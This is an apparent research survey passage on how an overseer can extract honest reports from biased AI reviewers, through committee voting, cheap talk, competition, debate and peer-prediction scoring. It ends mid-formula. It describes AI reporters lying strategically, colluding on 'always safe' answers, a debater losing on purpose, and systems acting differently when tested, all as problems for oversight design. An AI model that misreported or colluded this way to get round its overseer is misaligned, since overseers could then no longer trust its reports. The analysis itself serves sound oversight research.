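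The overseer needs only a lower limit on the reporters' accuracy, and can use more scrutiny if it is unsure. It does not need to know what the reporters want, which helps when nobody can determine an AI system's preferences. The proofs do assume that, in every state, each reporter prefers one action to all others by some minimum margin.

One drawback is that a reporter with almost no influence has little reason to work hard at finding out the truth.

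Gerardi and colleagues assume independent errors, but argue that correlated observations would make honesty more attractive, because an honest reporter would more often be in the majority. Correlation can still harm the decision. If nine copies of one model overlook the same flaw, all nine reports will pass scrutiny and the overseer will install the change.

When the reporters have the same known bias, the overseer can decide using only their votes. In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2024) find the best mechanism for reporters that each observe one favourable or unfavourable sign. The overseer accepts only if the number of approvals is neither too low nor too high.

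In their example, nine reporters each see a favourable sign with probability 2/3 in the good state and 1/3 in the bad one. The reporters want acceptance if at least three signs are favourable, while the overseer wants at least five. If the overseer required five approvals, a reporter with an unfavourable sign could change the decision only when exactly four others approve. It would want acceptance in that case, so it would approve too.

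Suppose that in the example the two states are equally likely and accepting in the good state is worth 1 to everyone. Accepting in the bad state is worth −1 to the overseer but only −1/16 to each reporter. The overseer accepts after four to eight approvals and rejects otherwise. A false approval then helps the reporter if exactly three others approve, and hurts the reporter if all eight others do. The average gain is 0.011 and the average loss is 0.013, so the reporter does better by being honest. The overseer gets 82% of what it would get if it could see every sign, compared with 52% if it accepted whenever the reporters wanted it to.

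Kattwinkel and Winter compare their result to a Talmudic rule under which a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if the judges voted unanimously to convict. They prove that when the conflict of interest is large enough, the best rule either acquits on a unanimous vote to convict, as the Talmudic rule did, or ignores the votes.

The overseer can also compute such rules. *Online Mechanism Design for Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm for reporters who have identical preferences, equally reliable observations and only a few possible observations each. An overseer that doesn't know the payoffs or error rates can learn a good rule over many decisions, but the paper proves that the overseer can't guarantee learning one without sometimes giving the reporters a reason to lie.

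### When no report can be checked against another

If one reviewer has read only the login code and another only the payment code, and flaws in the two are unrelated, their reports can't contradict each other. Best and colleagues show that the overseer can still do better with two such reporters than with one that knows everything.

In their example, each of two reporters observes −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely, and the state is the sum of their observations. Acceptance is worth the sum to the overseer and the sum plus 3 to each reporter. The sum is never below −2, so the reporters always want acceptance. A single reporter that knew the sum would therefore be no use to the overseer, who would get 0 on average.

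With two reporters, the overseer can reject if the reported sum is negative, accept if it is 0, and accept with probability 1/3 if it is positive. Consider a reporter that has observed 0 and is thinking of reporting 1:

| Other reporter's observation | Value of acceptance to this reporter | Chance of acceptance after reporting 0 | Chance of acceptance after reporting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
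| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An honest report brings (0 + 3 + 4/3)/3 = 13/9 on average, and the lie brings (2 + 1 + 4/3)/3 = 13/9, so the reporter gains nothing by lying. Reporting −1 would bring only 4/3. Reporters that have observed −1 or 1 can't gain by lying either.

The overseer's average payoff is 1/3 × (2/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 2) = 4/27, or about 0.15, compared with 4/9 if it knew the sum. The rule works because neither reporter knows what the other observed. A reporter that overstates its own observation gains if the other's is low but can lose if it isn't, whereas a lone reporter could always name a sum of 0.

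The overseer can raise its payoff slightly, to 10/63, by looking at more than the sum of the reports. It always accepts after reports of −1 and 1, but accepts after two 0s only with probability 3/7. It accepts with probability 5/7 after a 0 and a 1. It always rejects after two 1s or when the sum is negative.

Best and colleagues define the state as the sum of *N* independent observations divided by √*N*, so each member of a larger group holds a smaller share of the same total information. As *N* grows, the optimal rule approaches a simpler one that accepts if the reported state lies between two cutoffs and rejects otherwise.

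Suppose the state is measured in standard deviations, and the overseer gains from acceptance when it is above 0, while the reporters gain when it is above −1. Best and colleagues' conditions then give cutoffs of about −0.51 and 1.96. A slight overstatement changes the decision only if the state is just below one of these cutoffs. At the lower cutoff, it turns a rejection into an acceptance worth 0.49 to the reporter. At the upper cutoff, it turns an acceptance worth 2.96 into a rejection. The loss is six times as large as the gain, but states near the lower cutoff are six times as likely, so the reporter gains nothing on average.

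The overseer therefore rejects the best 2.5% of cases, even though everyone would want them accepted. This deters overstatement with the smallest loss to the overseer, because honest reports seldom add up to such a high total and overstatement raises the chance of one by a large proportion. The overseer's average payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.24 if it follows the reporters' wishes and 0.40 if it knows the state.

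Adding reporters does not close the gap. In the model of Gerardi and colleagues, each new reporter adds information about the same state. Here, a larger group only divides the information more finely, so the probability that the state lies between −1 and 0, where the two sides disagree, stays at 34%. If each new reporter instead brought another piece of the same size, the sum would vary more widely as the group grew. With enough reporters, it would rarely fall in the disputed range, and the overseer could almost always follow the reporters' wishes.

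### What to ask about the reporters' inputs

An overseer of AI systems often decides what each system reads, so it can choose both the mechanism and which reporter gets what information. It should begin by finding out what each reporter has seen. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a test of how well models write instructions for other models, notes that the instructions show what information each agent starts with. But agents may later open other files or exchange messages, so the overseer also needs records of what they did.

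The overseer should then ask whether at least two reporters have seen each important part of the state. If only one has read the payment code, the overseer can't check its report against another, but it can assign a second reader. Best and colleagues leave open whether comparing reports within small groups that see nearly the same thing could remove the loss in a large population.

The overseer should also ask whether the reporters must pool their information themselves. HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado, gives each AI agent some common information and a private clue before a group discussion. Human groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and according to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models reproduce many of the failures of human groups. The overseer can avoid this problem by collecting the reports separately and combining them by a fixed rule.

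The overseer needs to know how often honest reports differ and whether the reporters make the same mistakes. It can estimate both by giving the reporters changes whose flaws it already knows. If honest reports often differ, a harsh outcome for disagreement will often fall on honest reporters. Two copies of one model may agree because they miss the same flaws, so rare mismatches don't prove that the reporters are accurate.

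## Using reporters whose biases differ

Reporters that want different things have mostly made the overseer's task harder so far. If one reviewer wants every change installed and another wants every change rejected, the overseer learns nothing from their reports unless it can threaten an outcome that both dislike. But when a decision has more than one part, the overseer can use the difference between two reporters' biases to find the truth.

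### Asking each reporter a different question

Suppose the company must choose what share of its computers gets change A and what share gets change B. One reviewer wants both shares to be 10 percentage points higher than the company would. The other wants A's share to be 10 points higher and B's to be 10 points lower. Each reviewer's loss is the squared difference between the share chosen and the share it wants, summed over the two changes.

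The first reviewer wants to exaggerate both shares by the same amount, so it has no reason to misstate the difference between them. The second wants to exaggerate A's share and understate B's by the same amount, so it has no reason to misstate their sum. The overseer can ask the first reviewer only for the difference and the second only for the sum. If the right shares are 60% for A and 30% for B, the honest answers are a difference of 30 and a sum of 90. The overseer can then calculate A's share as (90 + 30) / 2 = 60% and B's as (90 − 30) / 2 = 30%.

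If the first reviewer claims a difference of 40, the overseer chooses 65% and 25%. The first reviewer wanted 70% and 40%, so its loss rises from 10² + 10² = 200 to 5² + 15² = 250. It would like to raise the sum, but only the second reviewer's answer affects the sum.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that an overseer can learn the state from two reviewers with almost any pair of biases. The state can be drawn as a point on a map, with the share of A running east and the share of B running north. Each reviewer's bias is an arrow from the state to the point that reviewer prefers. On the line through the state at right angles to the first reviewer's arrow, the state is the point closest to what the first reviewer wants. The overseer therefore asks the second reviewer which of the lines at that angle the state is on, and lets the first reviewer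 pick the point on it. The same holds with the roles swapped, so each reviewer names one line and the two lines cross at the state.

If the arrows are not at right angles, the questions can look odd. Suppose one reviewer wants more of A only, and the other wants more of both A and B, by equal amounts. The overseer should ask the first for the total and the second for the amount of A. The second reviewer would like more of A, but with the total fixed it would lose as much of B, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

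The size of the biases doesn't matter, only their direction. The construction fails only if both biases lie along one line, as they always do when the overseer has a single number to choose. If the shares can be any numbers, every pair of answers describes some state, so the overseer can believe both answers without a disagreement outcome or any commitment.

Battaglini's 1999 draft of the paper adds that, with squared losses, honesty is the reporters' only equilibrium under this rule. In the first example, both reviewers would gain if they agreed to add 10 points to A by reporting 40 and 100, but each would then gain more by returning to its honest answer. The rule for two reviewers that both want installation also has an equilibrium in which both always say "safe".

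### Limits of the construction

In practice, a share can't be below 0% or above 100%. Suppose neither change should go on any computer. The second reviewer honestly reports a sum of 0, but the first claims a difference of 20, which implies 10% for A and −10% for B. If the overseer treats −10% as 0%, it installs A on 10% of the computers, and the first reviewer's loss falls from 200 to 100. The overseer therefore needs a disagreement outcome after all. Ambrus and Takahashi raise this objection. Their results on limited ranges apply again, so if the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no response deters every lie.

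The overseer also has to know the direction of each bias exactly, because otherwise the size of the bias matters. If the first reviewer actually wants 12 points more of A and 8 points more of B, it will overstate the difference by 4, and the overseer will choose 2 points too much of A and 2 points too little of B. If the bias is ten times as large, so is the error.

Finally, the construction needs a decision with at least two parts that can vary by degrees, so it doesn't help an overseer that can only install or reject a single change.

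### A laboratory test

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested Battaglini's equilibrium with 249 students in New York. In each group of three, two senders saw the true point on each of two circles, and each recommended a point on both circles. The receiver, who had not seen the true points, then chose a point on each circle. Each circle had 360 positions, so there were 129,600 possible states. Because positions on a circle wrap around, no pair of recommendations could imply an impossible state.

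A player earned $20 if the choice matched their ideal, and $8 less for every 45 degrees between them, down to a minimum of $5. The receiver's ideal was the true state. Each sender's ideal was about 60 degrees away from it, in a direction that everyone knew. The students played 15 rounds, five in each role, and then five more as receivers.

The three main versions differed only in the directions of the biases. In theory, the receiver can learn the state in all three. The last column of the table shows how far, on average, the receivers got from an uninformed guess (0%) to the exact state (100%).

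| Senders' biases | Receiver chose the exact state | Average progress towards the state |
|---|---|---|
| Each sender biased on a different circle, by 60° | 23.0% | 77% |
| Opposed on one circle (30° and 50°), alike on the other (50° and 30°) | 0.2% | 57% |
| Opposed on one circle, alike on the other, all 45° | 0.0% | 40% |

In the first version, the receiver only has to believe each sender about the circle on which that sender is unbiased. In the other two, the receiver has to use the gap between the senders' recommendations on one circle to correct the choice on the other. In the third version, the students should have given that gap a weight of one half, but Vespa and Wilson estimate that the students gave it almost none, treating the circles as two separate problems.

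The senders did better. They tended to exaggerate in the direction of their own bias, as the equilibrium predicts, but did so less consistently in the second and third versions. Noise in the senders' recommendations explains at most half of the receivers' losses.

An overseer can have a program do the arithmetic, so the receivers' mistake is a minor concern. It can also follow the first version and ask each reporter a single question whose answer it can believe. The limited range is harder to get around. Vespa and Wilson describe an experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) in which receivers learned significantly less when senders could imply an impossible state.

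### Competition between AI systems

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when several AI systems, none of which shares the overseer's goals, can be as useful as one that does. They study decisions of any kind, including a choice between two actions.

Their main condition is that some weighted combination of the systems' utilities comes close to the overseer's own. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the overseer's utility from action *a* in state *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be that of system *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that

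|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action and state. The weights sum to 1, though this is only a convention when the match is exact. The overseer doesn't have to know them.

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours the drugs of one company. If every relevant company has a model, these biases cancel out in the average, leaving only the preference for good treatment.

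Suppose the company cares equally about speed and security, while one system cares only about speed and the other only about security. Every change makes the software faster, but a leaky change harms security far more than a sound one. The table shows how much each party gains if a change is installed rather than rejected. The last two rows add a shared bias, which gives both systems an extra 6 from any installation.

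| | Sound change | Leaky change |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 | −2 |
| Speed system | 3 | 3 |
| Security system | −1 | −5 |
| Speed system with shared bias | 9 | 9 |
| Security system with shared bias | 5 | 1 |

Without the shared bias, the company's gain is the sum of the two systems' gains, so the condition holds with *ε* = 0. When both systems share the bias, they both gain from installing a leaky change, while the company loses. No combination of their gains with non-negative weights can match the company's loss, and adding more systems with the same bias would not help.

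In the game, each system's developer first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how the system will answer questions given what it observes. The overseer sees these rules and decides how to question the systems. The systems then observe the facts of the case, and the overseer talks to each one privately before choosing an action.

Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned system could lead the overseer to its best action, the overseer does almost as well in every equilibrium of this game, losing at most 2*ε* on average.

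Suppose 60% of changes are sound. An overseer that learns nothing installs everything and gains 0.4 on average, compared with 1.2 if it could tell which changes are sound. If neither system has the shared bias, silence by both is not an equilibrium. The security system gets −2.6 on average when the overseer installs everything and −0.6 when it installs only sound changes, so its developer would rather have it reveal the truth. The general proof uses the same idea, since the overseer's utility is a weighted sum of the systems' utilities and whatever would benefit the overseer would therefore benefit at least one of them. With the shared bias, both systems do best when the overseer installs everything, so silence is an equilibrium and the overseer gains only 0.4.

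This is consistent with the earlier finding that an eager and a wary reviewer reveal nothing about a choice between two actions, even though the speed system wants every change installed and the security system wants every change rejected. The earlier reviewers decided what to say after reading the code, when the wary one would call any change unsafe. Here the developers choose a rule that covers both sound and leaky changes, and the overseer knows the rule.

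Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a deployed model has fixed weights, but the theorem requires more than that. A model with fixed weights can still work out which answer about the code in front of it would best serve its own preferences, and nobody can yet rule this out by reading the weights. If it does, the earlier result applies. Collina and colleagues accept that theoretical models that don't assume commitment may fit better as AI agents become more adaptive.

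### How often the condition might hold

The condition could also hold because developers try to give their systems the overseer's goals and fail in different ways. If each system's utility is the overseer's plus an independent error that averages zero, the errors tend to cancel when averaged over many systems, leaving an average close to the overseer's utility. With utilities between 0 and 1, ten actions and ten states, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 systems for a 95% chance that *ε* is at most 0.1. Systems with similar training may well share errors, which would not average out.

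Collina and colleagues looked for such combinations in data. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a person, then under 100 rewordings of that prompt that each stood in for an imperfectly aligned system. The best non-negative combination of the rewordings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single rewording. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real people, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did much worse than the best combination, and for films it was worse than the best single rewording. In survey data, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than any one model did.

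These results show that combinations can be closer to a person's judgements than any single model, but the condition is stricter. It limits the largest error over all actions and states, whereas the tests measured average squared error. Rewording a prompt is also a mild way to create differences, so the tests give little evidence about preferences that come from training.

A separate simulation used tables of utilities for up to six systems to compute the equilibria of a game in which the overseer picks one system. The overseer always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases adding a second system improved the overseer's result significantly. No language models played the game, so the simulation tests the mathematics rather than how AI systems behave.

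### What the overseer must be able to do

The first guarantee requires the overseer to know how likely each state is and how each system would answer in that state, question the systems in the best possible way, and draw the right conclusions from their answers. The developers must also find an equilibrium, which is computationally hard even in simpler games.

The systems also have to respond to each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers an acquittal. The judge's utility is the sum of theirs, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer acts as if the judge had no other source, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because an uninformed judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge then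 reaches the right verdict two thirds of the time, no better than by convicting everyone.

Collina and colleagues offer a second guarantee for a less sophisticated overseer, one that states its honest estimate of each action's value in every round and then usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. The guarantee assumes that the overseer's own information largely overlaps with the systems'. The bound is also very loose. With two actions, it ensures that the overseer's estimates are within 0.1 of the right values 90% of the time only after about 60 trillion rounds of conversation.

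In the third, more practical guarantee, the overseer tries out all the systems and then uses only the one whose rule serves it best on average. Under the same condition on utilities, the overseer again gets within 2*ε* of what a perfectly aligned system would provide. Any system could get itself chosen by offering the aligned rule, so if none does, the winning rule must already be nearly as good. However, the overseer has to judge how good each system's advice is, which probably means learning the true state in a sample of cases. The comparison could also be misleading if a system behaves differently during the trial.

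### Rewards that depend on the other system's action

If the human overseer can reward the systems, they can use opposed biases more directly. Bergemann and colleagues study two agents that both observe the state and each take an action instead of sending a report. The overseer wants both actions to equal the state *θ*, but agent *i* wants its action to be *θ* + *b*ᵢ. The overseer doesn't know either bias but knows a curve that links them. The reward depends only on the gap between the two actions, so the overseer never needs to learn the state.

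In the simplest case, the two biases are always equal and opposite. The formula then gives both agents the same penalty, (1/(2*η*) − 1/2) times the squared gap, where *η* is a small number that the human chooses. With *η* = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the squared gap.

Suppose the biases are 1 and −1. The penalty pulls the agents' actions towards each other, and in equilibrium they choose *θ* + 0.1 and *θ* − 0.1. If the first agent chose a higher action, its penalty would increase by more than it gained. Each action is 0.1 from the target, so the human's total loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A smaller *η* means a larger penalty and a smaller loss.

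The agents choose points near the truth only because the truth lies halfway between the points they prefer. If the biases were 1 and −0.5, the agents would choose about *θ* + 0.33 and *θ* + 0.18 under the same penalty. If both biases were 1, both agents would choose *θ* + 1 and incur no penalty.

For other curves, Bergemann and colleagues adjust the rewards so that the agents still end up on either side of the truth. In equilibrium, the gap between the agents' actions, divided by *η*, equals the difference between their biases. A difference of 2 could come from biases of 1 and −1, or from 1.5 and −0.5. If the human knows a curve on which one bias falls as the other rises, only one pair of biases on it has that difference, so the rewards can correct for both. Without the curve, the human can't work out both biases from their difference alone. Bergemann and colleagues leave open which coupled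 rewards would be best in that case.

The human must also know how much the agents care about their preferred actions compared with the reward. If the agent with bias 1 cares three times as much as the formula assumes, the actions settle at about *θ* + 0.57 and *θ* + 0.29. For AI systems whose preferences come from training, the strength of these preferences may be as hard to find out as the biases.

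### Debate

An overseer can also make two systems' interests exactly opposed by rewarding only the winner of an argument. In the debate method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim and a human picks the winner. The human would learn nothing from opposed reporters' bare claims, so the method relies on arguments that the human can partly check, and on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A dishonest debater may still make an argument so complicated that finding its flaw takes an impractical amount of computation. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a protocol in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the answer is not too sensitive to small errors in judging the steps. Collina and colleagues point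 out that work on debate assumes the systems want to win, whereas the systems in their own model care about what the human does afterwards. A debater that cares about both might lose on purpose to get the decision it prefers.

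## Rewarding reports by how they match other reports

An overseer that never learns the state can still reward a report based on its statistical relation to other reporters' reports. This is *peer scoring*, which most of the literature calls peer prediction. It can work because a reviewer that finds a flaw in the change also learns something about what the other reviewer has probably found.

Suppose half of all changes are safe, and each of two reviewers independently reads a change correctly 90% of the time. Their readings match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. So whichever reading a reviewer gets, it assigns probability 0.82 to the other having the same one.

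### Bets on another report

The idea comes from auction theory. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, study a seller whose bidders know things about each other that the seller does not. They work out when the seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The seller does this by attaching to each bid a suitable lottery whose result depends on the other bids.

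In the software example, the overseer can attach a bet to each report. A reviewer wins 18 points if the other reviewer's report matches its own and loses 82 if it doesn't. An honest reviewer gets 0.82 × 18 − 0.18 × 82 = 0 on average. A liar gets 0.18 × 18 − 0.82 × 82 = −64. Multiplying both amounts by the same factor keeps the honest average at 0, so the overseer can raise them until a liar's average loss exceeds anything it could gain by lying.

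With more than two possible observations, it is harder to find a bet that is fair to a reporter that made one observation and a losing bet for a reporter that made any other. No such bet exists if the first reporter's belief about its peers is a weighted average of the beliefs that go with the other observations. A seller wants the bet to be fair because anything honest bidders win comes out of its revenue. An overseer that rewards reporters with points can let honest reporters win, so it only needs different observations to produce different beliefs.

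### Scoring a report as a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, turned the idea into a practical method for product ratings and grant reviews. The overseer must know how common each state is and how often reporters misread it. It asks each reporter only for its observation and picks another reporter as the reference. From the first report, it calculates the probability of each report the reference might give, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that prediction against the reference's actual report. The reporter doesn't have to calculate anything. If it trusts the overseer's arithmetic and expects the reference to be honest, it gets the highest expected score by telling the truth, because the overseer then makes the prediction the reporter would have made itself.

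When one reviewer reports "safe", the overseer assigns a probability of 0.82 to the other reviewer also reporting "safe". Under the quadratic score, a match scores 2 × 0.82 − (0.82² + 0.18²) = 0.94 and a mismatch scores 2 × 0.18 − 0.70 = −0.34. If the other reviewer is honest, a truthful report scores 0.82 × 0.94 − 0.18 × 0.34, or about 0.70, on average, and a lie scores about −0.11.

This amounts to a reward for agreement when the two states are equally likely, but rewarding agreement can encourage false reports when one state is much more common. Suppose 95% of changes are safe. A reviewer that sees a flaw then believes the other will report one with a probability of only 0.36, because its own reading may well be a mistake. If it is rewarded only for agreement, it will say "safe". The quadratic score treats a report of "unsafe" as a prediction that the other reviewer will report a flaw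 with probability 0.36, and a report of "safe" as a prediction of 0.10. The reviewer therefore expects a score of 0.54 for telling the truth and 0.41 for lying. Its report of a flaw scores higher when the other reviewer says "safe" (0.74) than when the other reviewer agrees (0.17), because the prediction gave "safe" the higher probability.

The score also gives reviewers a reason to read the code. With even odds, a reviewer that guesses earns 0.30 against an honest peer, 0.41 less than one that reads the code and reports honestly. If that difference isn't worth the effort of reading, the overseer can multiply all the scores by a constant large enough to make reading worthwhile, and honesty remains the best answer.

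When reviewers report in turn and see earlier reports, the overseer can score each one on its prediction of the next report. The last reviewer has no later report to be scored against, so it has no reason to be honest. That removes the previous reviewer's reason to be honest, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues propose scoring the last three reviewers in a ring, each against another, and keeping their reports secret until all three have answered.

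### Why "always safe" pays better

Honesty is not the only equilibrium of this game. The table shows a reviewer's average score with even odds:

| This reviewer | Other reviewer honest | Other reviewer always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always reports the opposite | −0.11 | 0.30 |
| Always says "safe" | 0.30 | 0.94 |

If both always say "safe", each earns 0.94 without reading anything, and neither gains by changing its strategy alone. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports don't depend on what the reporters observed. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with two reporters, one task and two possible answers, any scoring rule that asks only for the observation and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher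 reward than honesty.

The same problem appears when software is trained rather than paid. In *Water from Two Rocks*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) point out that two predictors trained to agree with each other will each give the same output for every input, such as a forecast of certain success for every start-up company.

### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

An overseer with many similar changes to judge can tell this empty agreement from real agreement. Honest reviewers agree more often when they report on the same change than when they report on different ones, while two reviewers that always say "safe" agree equally often in both cases.

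Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule in 2013 that uses this difference. Both reviewers read three changes. The overseer gives each of them 1 point if their reports on the first change match. It then compares one reviewer's report on the second change with the other's report on the third, and subtracts 1 point if those match. The reviewers must not know which change has which role.

| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same change | Agreement on different changes | Average score |
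|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always say "safe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Call half of the flawed-looking changes "safe" | 0.705 | 0.625 | 0.08 |
| Swap "safe" and "unsafe" | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

If each reviewer applies a fixed rule to what it saw in each change, no pair of rules scores higher than honest reporting, and only the swap scores as high. The swap would mislead an overseer that took the reports literally, but the reviewers would have to coordinate on it and would gain no points by doing so.

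The rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose reviewers can report "safe", "minor flaw" or "dangerous flaw", and often confuse the two kinds of flaw. The next table gives, for each pair of observations, the probability that two reviewers make them when reviewing the same change, minus the probability that they make them when reviewing different changes.

| | Other sees "safe" | Other sees "minor" | Other sees "dangerous" |
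|---|---|---|---|
| Sees "safe" | 0.150 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Sees "minor" | −0.075 | 0.0575 | 0.0175 |
| Sees "dangerous" | −0.075 | 0.0175 | 0.0575 |

Honest reviewers earn 0.265, the sum of the diagonal. If both call every flaw dangerous, they also match on the two pairs worth 0.0175 each, and earn 0.30. This kind of confusion is common wherever answers have a natural order. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Most questions with three or more possible grades failed the condition that the simple rule needs.

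Shnayder and colleagues' *Correlated Agreement* mechanism gives a point for every pair of reports with a positive entry in such a table, whether or not the reports are identical, and subtracts agreement across tasks in the same way. Honest reviewers score the sum of the positive entries, 0.30 here, and no strategies can score higher. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness, meaning that honesty scores at least as high as any other strategy and strictly higher than any strategy that ignores the observation.

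That allows ties. Calling every flaw dangerous still earns 0.30, so the reviewers no longer gain by failing to distinguish the two kinds of flaw, but they don't lose anything either. The overseer also has to know which entries are positive. It can estimate this from the reports, but the guarantee then becomes approximate and requires many tasks.

### Scores based on mutual information

A more general approach sets each reporter's reward equal to the *mutual information* between its report and its peer's, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. Mutual information is zero for unrelated reports, and a reporter cannot raise it by scrambling, merging or ignoring its observations. Honesty is therefore a best choice whatever the other reporter does, which is the stricter standard Hurwicz set in 1972. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of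 Tasks* (2021) calls a rule dominantly truthful if it meets that standard and also rewards honest reporting strictly more than uninformative reporting when the others are honest.

The overseer sees reports rather than probabilities, so it needs a payment that equals the mutual information on average. No such payment exists for Shannon's standard measure when the number of tasks is fixed. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, explains that the average payment over *d* tasks is always a polynomial of degree at most *d* in the probabilities of the possible pairs of reports. But Shannon's formula contains logarithms and is not a polynomial.

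Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that is one. With two possible answers, the overseer needs four changes, which it divides into two pairs. For each pair it counts how often the two reviewers gave each combination of reports, and calculates

*D* = (both "safe") × (both "unsafe") − ("safe", "unsafe") × ("unsafe", "safe").

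This is the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts. Each reviewer's reward is *D* for the first pair times *D* for the second. Honest reviewers average a *D* of 0.32 for each pair, so their reward averages 0.32² = 0.10. If either reviewer always says "safe", one row or column of the table is empty and the reward is 0. If one reviewer hides half of the flaws it sees, each average *D* halves and the average reward falls to a quarter of what honest reviewers get. Two reviewers whose readings tend to be opposite still do best by telling the truth, because the product of two negative values of *D* is positive.

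The overseer doesn't need to know any probabilities to use this rule, and the reviewers may hold different beliefs about them. However, the reward is noisy. Two honest reviewers with 90% accuracy get zero reward in about seven batches out of eight. Over enough tasks, the overseer can also use the scores to rank reporters. If at least three reporters are informative and their errors are independent, differences in average score are proportional to differences in how well the reports track the truth.

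*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) shows that the overseer has little choice of score. With two possible answers and three tasks or fewer, no score of this kind can give a non-zero average reward. With four or five tasks, the only ones that can are the determinant score and its multiples, and with six there are others. Kong's 2026 paper extends the lower limit to *n* possible answers, for which 2*n* tasks are necessary and sufficient. If one reporter grades on five levels and the other only says yes or no, no rule with a fixed number of tasks can give the first reporter a non-zero average reward.

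With three or more possible answers, the determinant score also gives no reward, even to honest reporters, if the beliefs that follow from one observation are an average of those that follow from the others. Aznag and colleagues avoid this problem by building a score from the quadratic rule and letting the number of tasks vary at random, with an average below three.

| Rule | What the overseer must know | Tasks | What honesty is guaranteed to be |
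|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score of Miller and colleagues | How common each state is, and the error rates | 1 | An equilibrium, though others may pay more |
| Agreement minus agreement across tasks | That only identical answers go together | 3 | The best-paid pair of strategies, tied with a swap of labels |
| Correlated Agreement | Which answers go together | 3 | At least as well paid as any other pair of strategies |
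| Determinant score | No probabilities | 2 for each possible answer | A best choice whatever the other does |
| Shannon mutual information | No probabilities | Unlimited | A best choice whatever the other does |

The guarantee for honest reporting, whatever the other reporter does, assumes that each reporter applies the same rule to every task. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, studies the determinant score when reporters see the whole batch before answering. Honesty remains an equilibrium, but two reporters that ignore the tasks and both answer "safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe" score 1 every time, while honest reporters with perfect information average 1/4. Giving each reporter the tasks in its own random order makes such patterns harder to match.

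Reporters can also give probabilities instead of verdicts. Kong and Schoenebeck score two forecasts by how well they agree on the same task, minus a penalty for agreement between forecasts on different tasks. They prove that honest forecasts of the state achieve the highest score if the state accounts for everything the two reporters' information has in common. Two copies of one model are unlikely to meet that condition, and when they don't, the score also rewards their shared mistakes.

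An overseer with a single question and a large crowd of reporters can use a different method. In Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the crowd predicted. If 30% of reviewers answer "unsafe" and the average prediction was 15%, "unsafe" scores well even though most reviewers answered "safe". People who hold a minority view tend to think it is more common than others do, so the truth has the highest expected score even for respondents who know they are in the minority. The original method requires an unlimited number of respondents. Later versions work with small groups but still require the predictions.

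### Using peer scores to govern actions

Bergemann and colleagues use the same idea for agents that act as well as report. Each agent reports its type, meaning what it wants, what it can do and what it believes. The overseer then tells it what to do. Let *β*ₜ(*s*) be the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to the others' types being *s*, and let *u*ₜ be its utility from the resulting actions. If the agent reports *t′* and the others report *s′*, its reward for doing as instructed is

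Λ [2*β*ₜ′(*s′*) − Σₛ *β*ₜ′(*s*)²] − *u*ₜ′,

and its reward for doing anything else is minus infinity. The bracket is the quadratic score for predicting the others' reports, and Λ is a multiplier that the overseer chooses. Subtracting *u*ₜ′ cancels the preferences the agent says it has, so an honest agent is left with only the score to care about.

Bergemann and colleagues' Proposition 7 says that if different types always have different beliefs about the others, a large enough Λ makes honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any instructions the agents are able to carry out. The proof compares what a lie costs with what it can gain. Let *p* be the agent's true belief, written as a list of probabilities, and *q* the belief that goes with the false report. The expected quadratic score is

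2*p*·*q* − |*q*|² = |*p*|² − |*p* − *q*|²,

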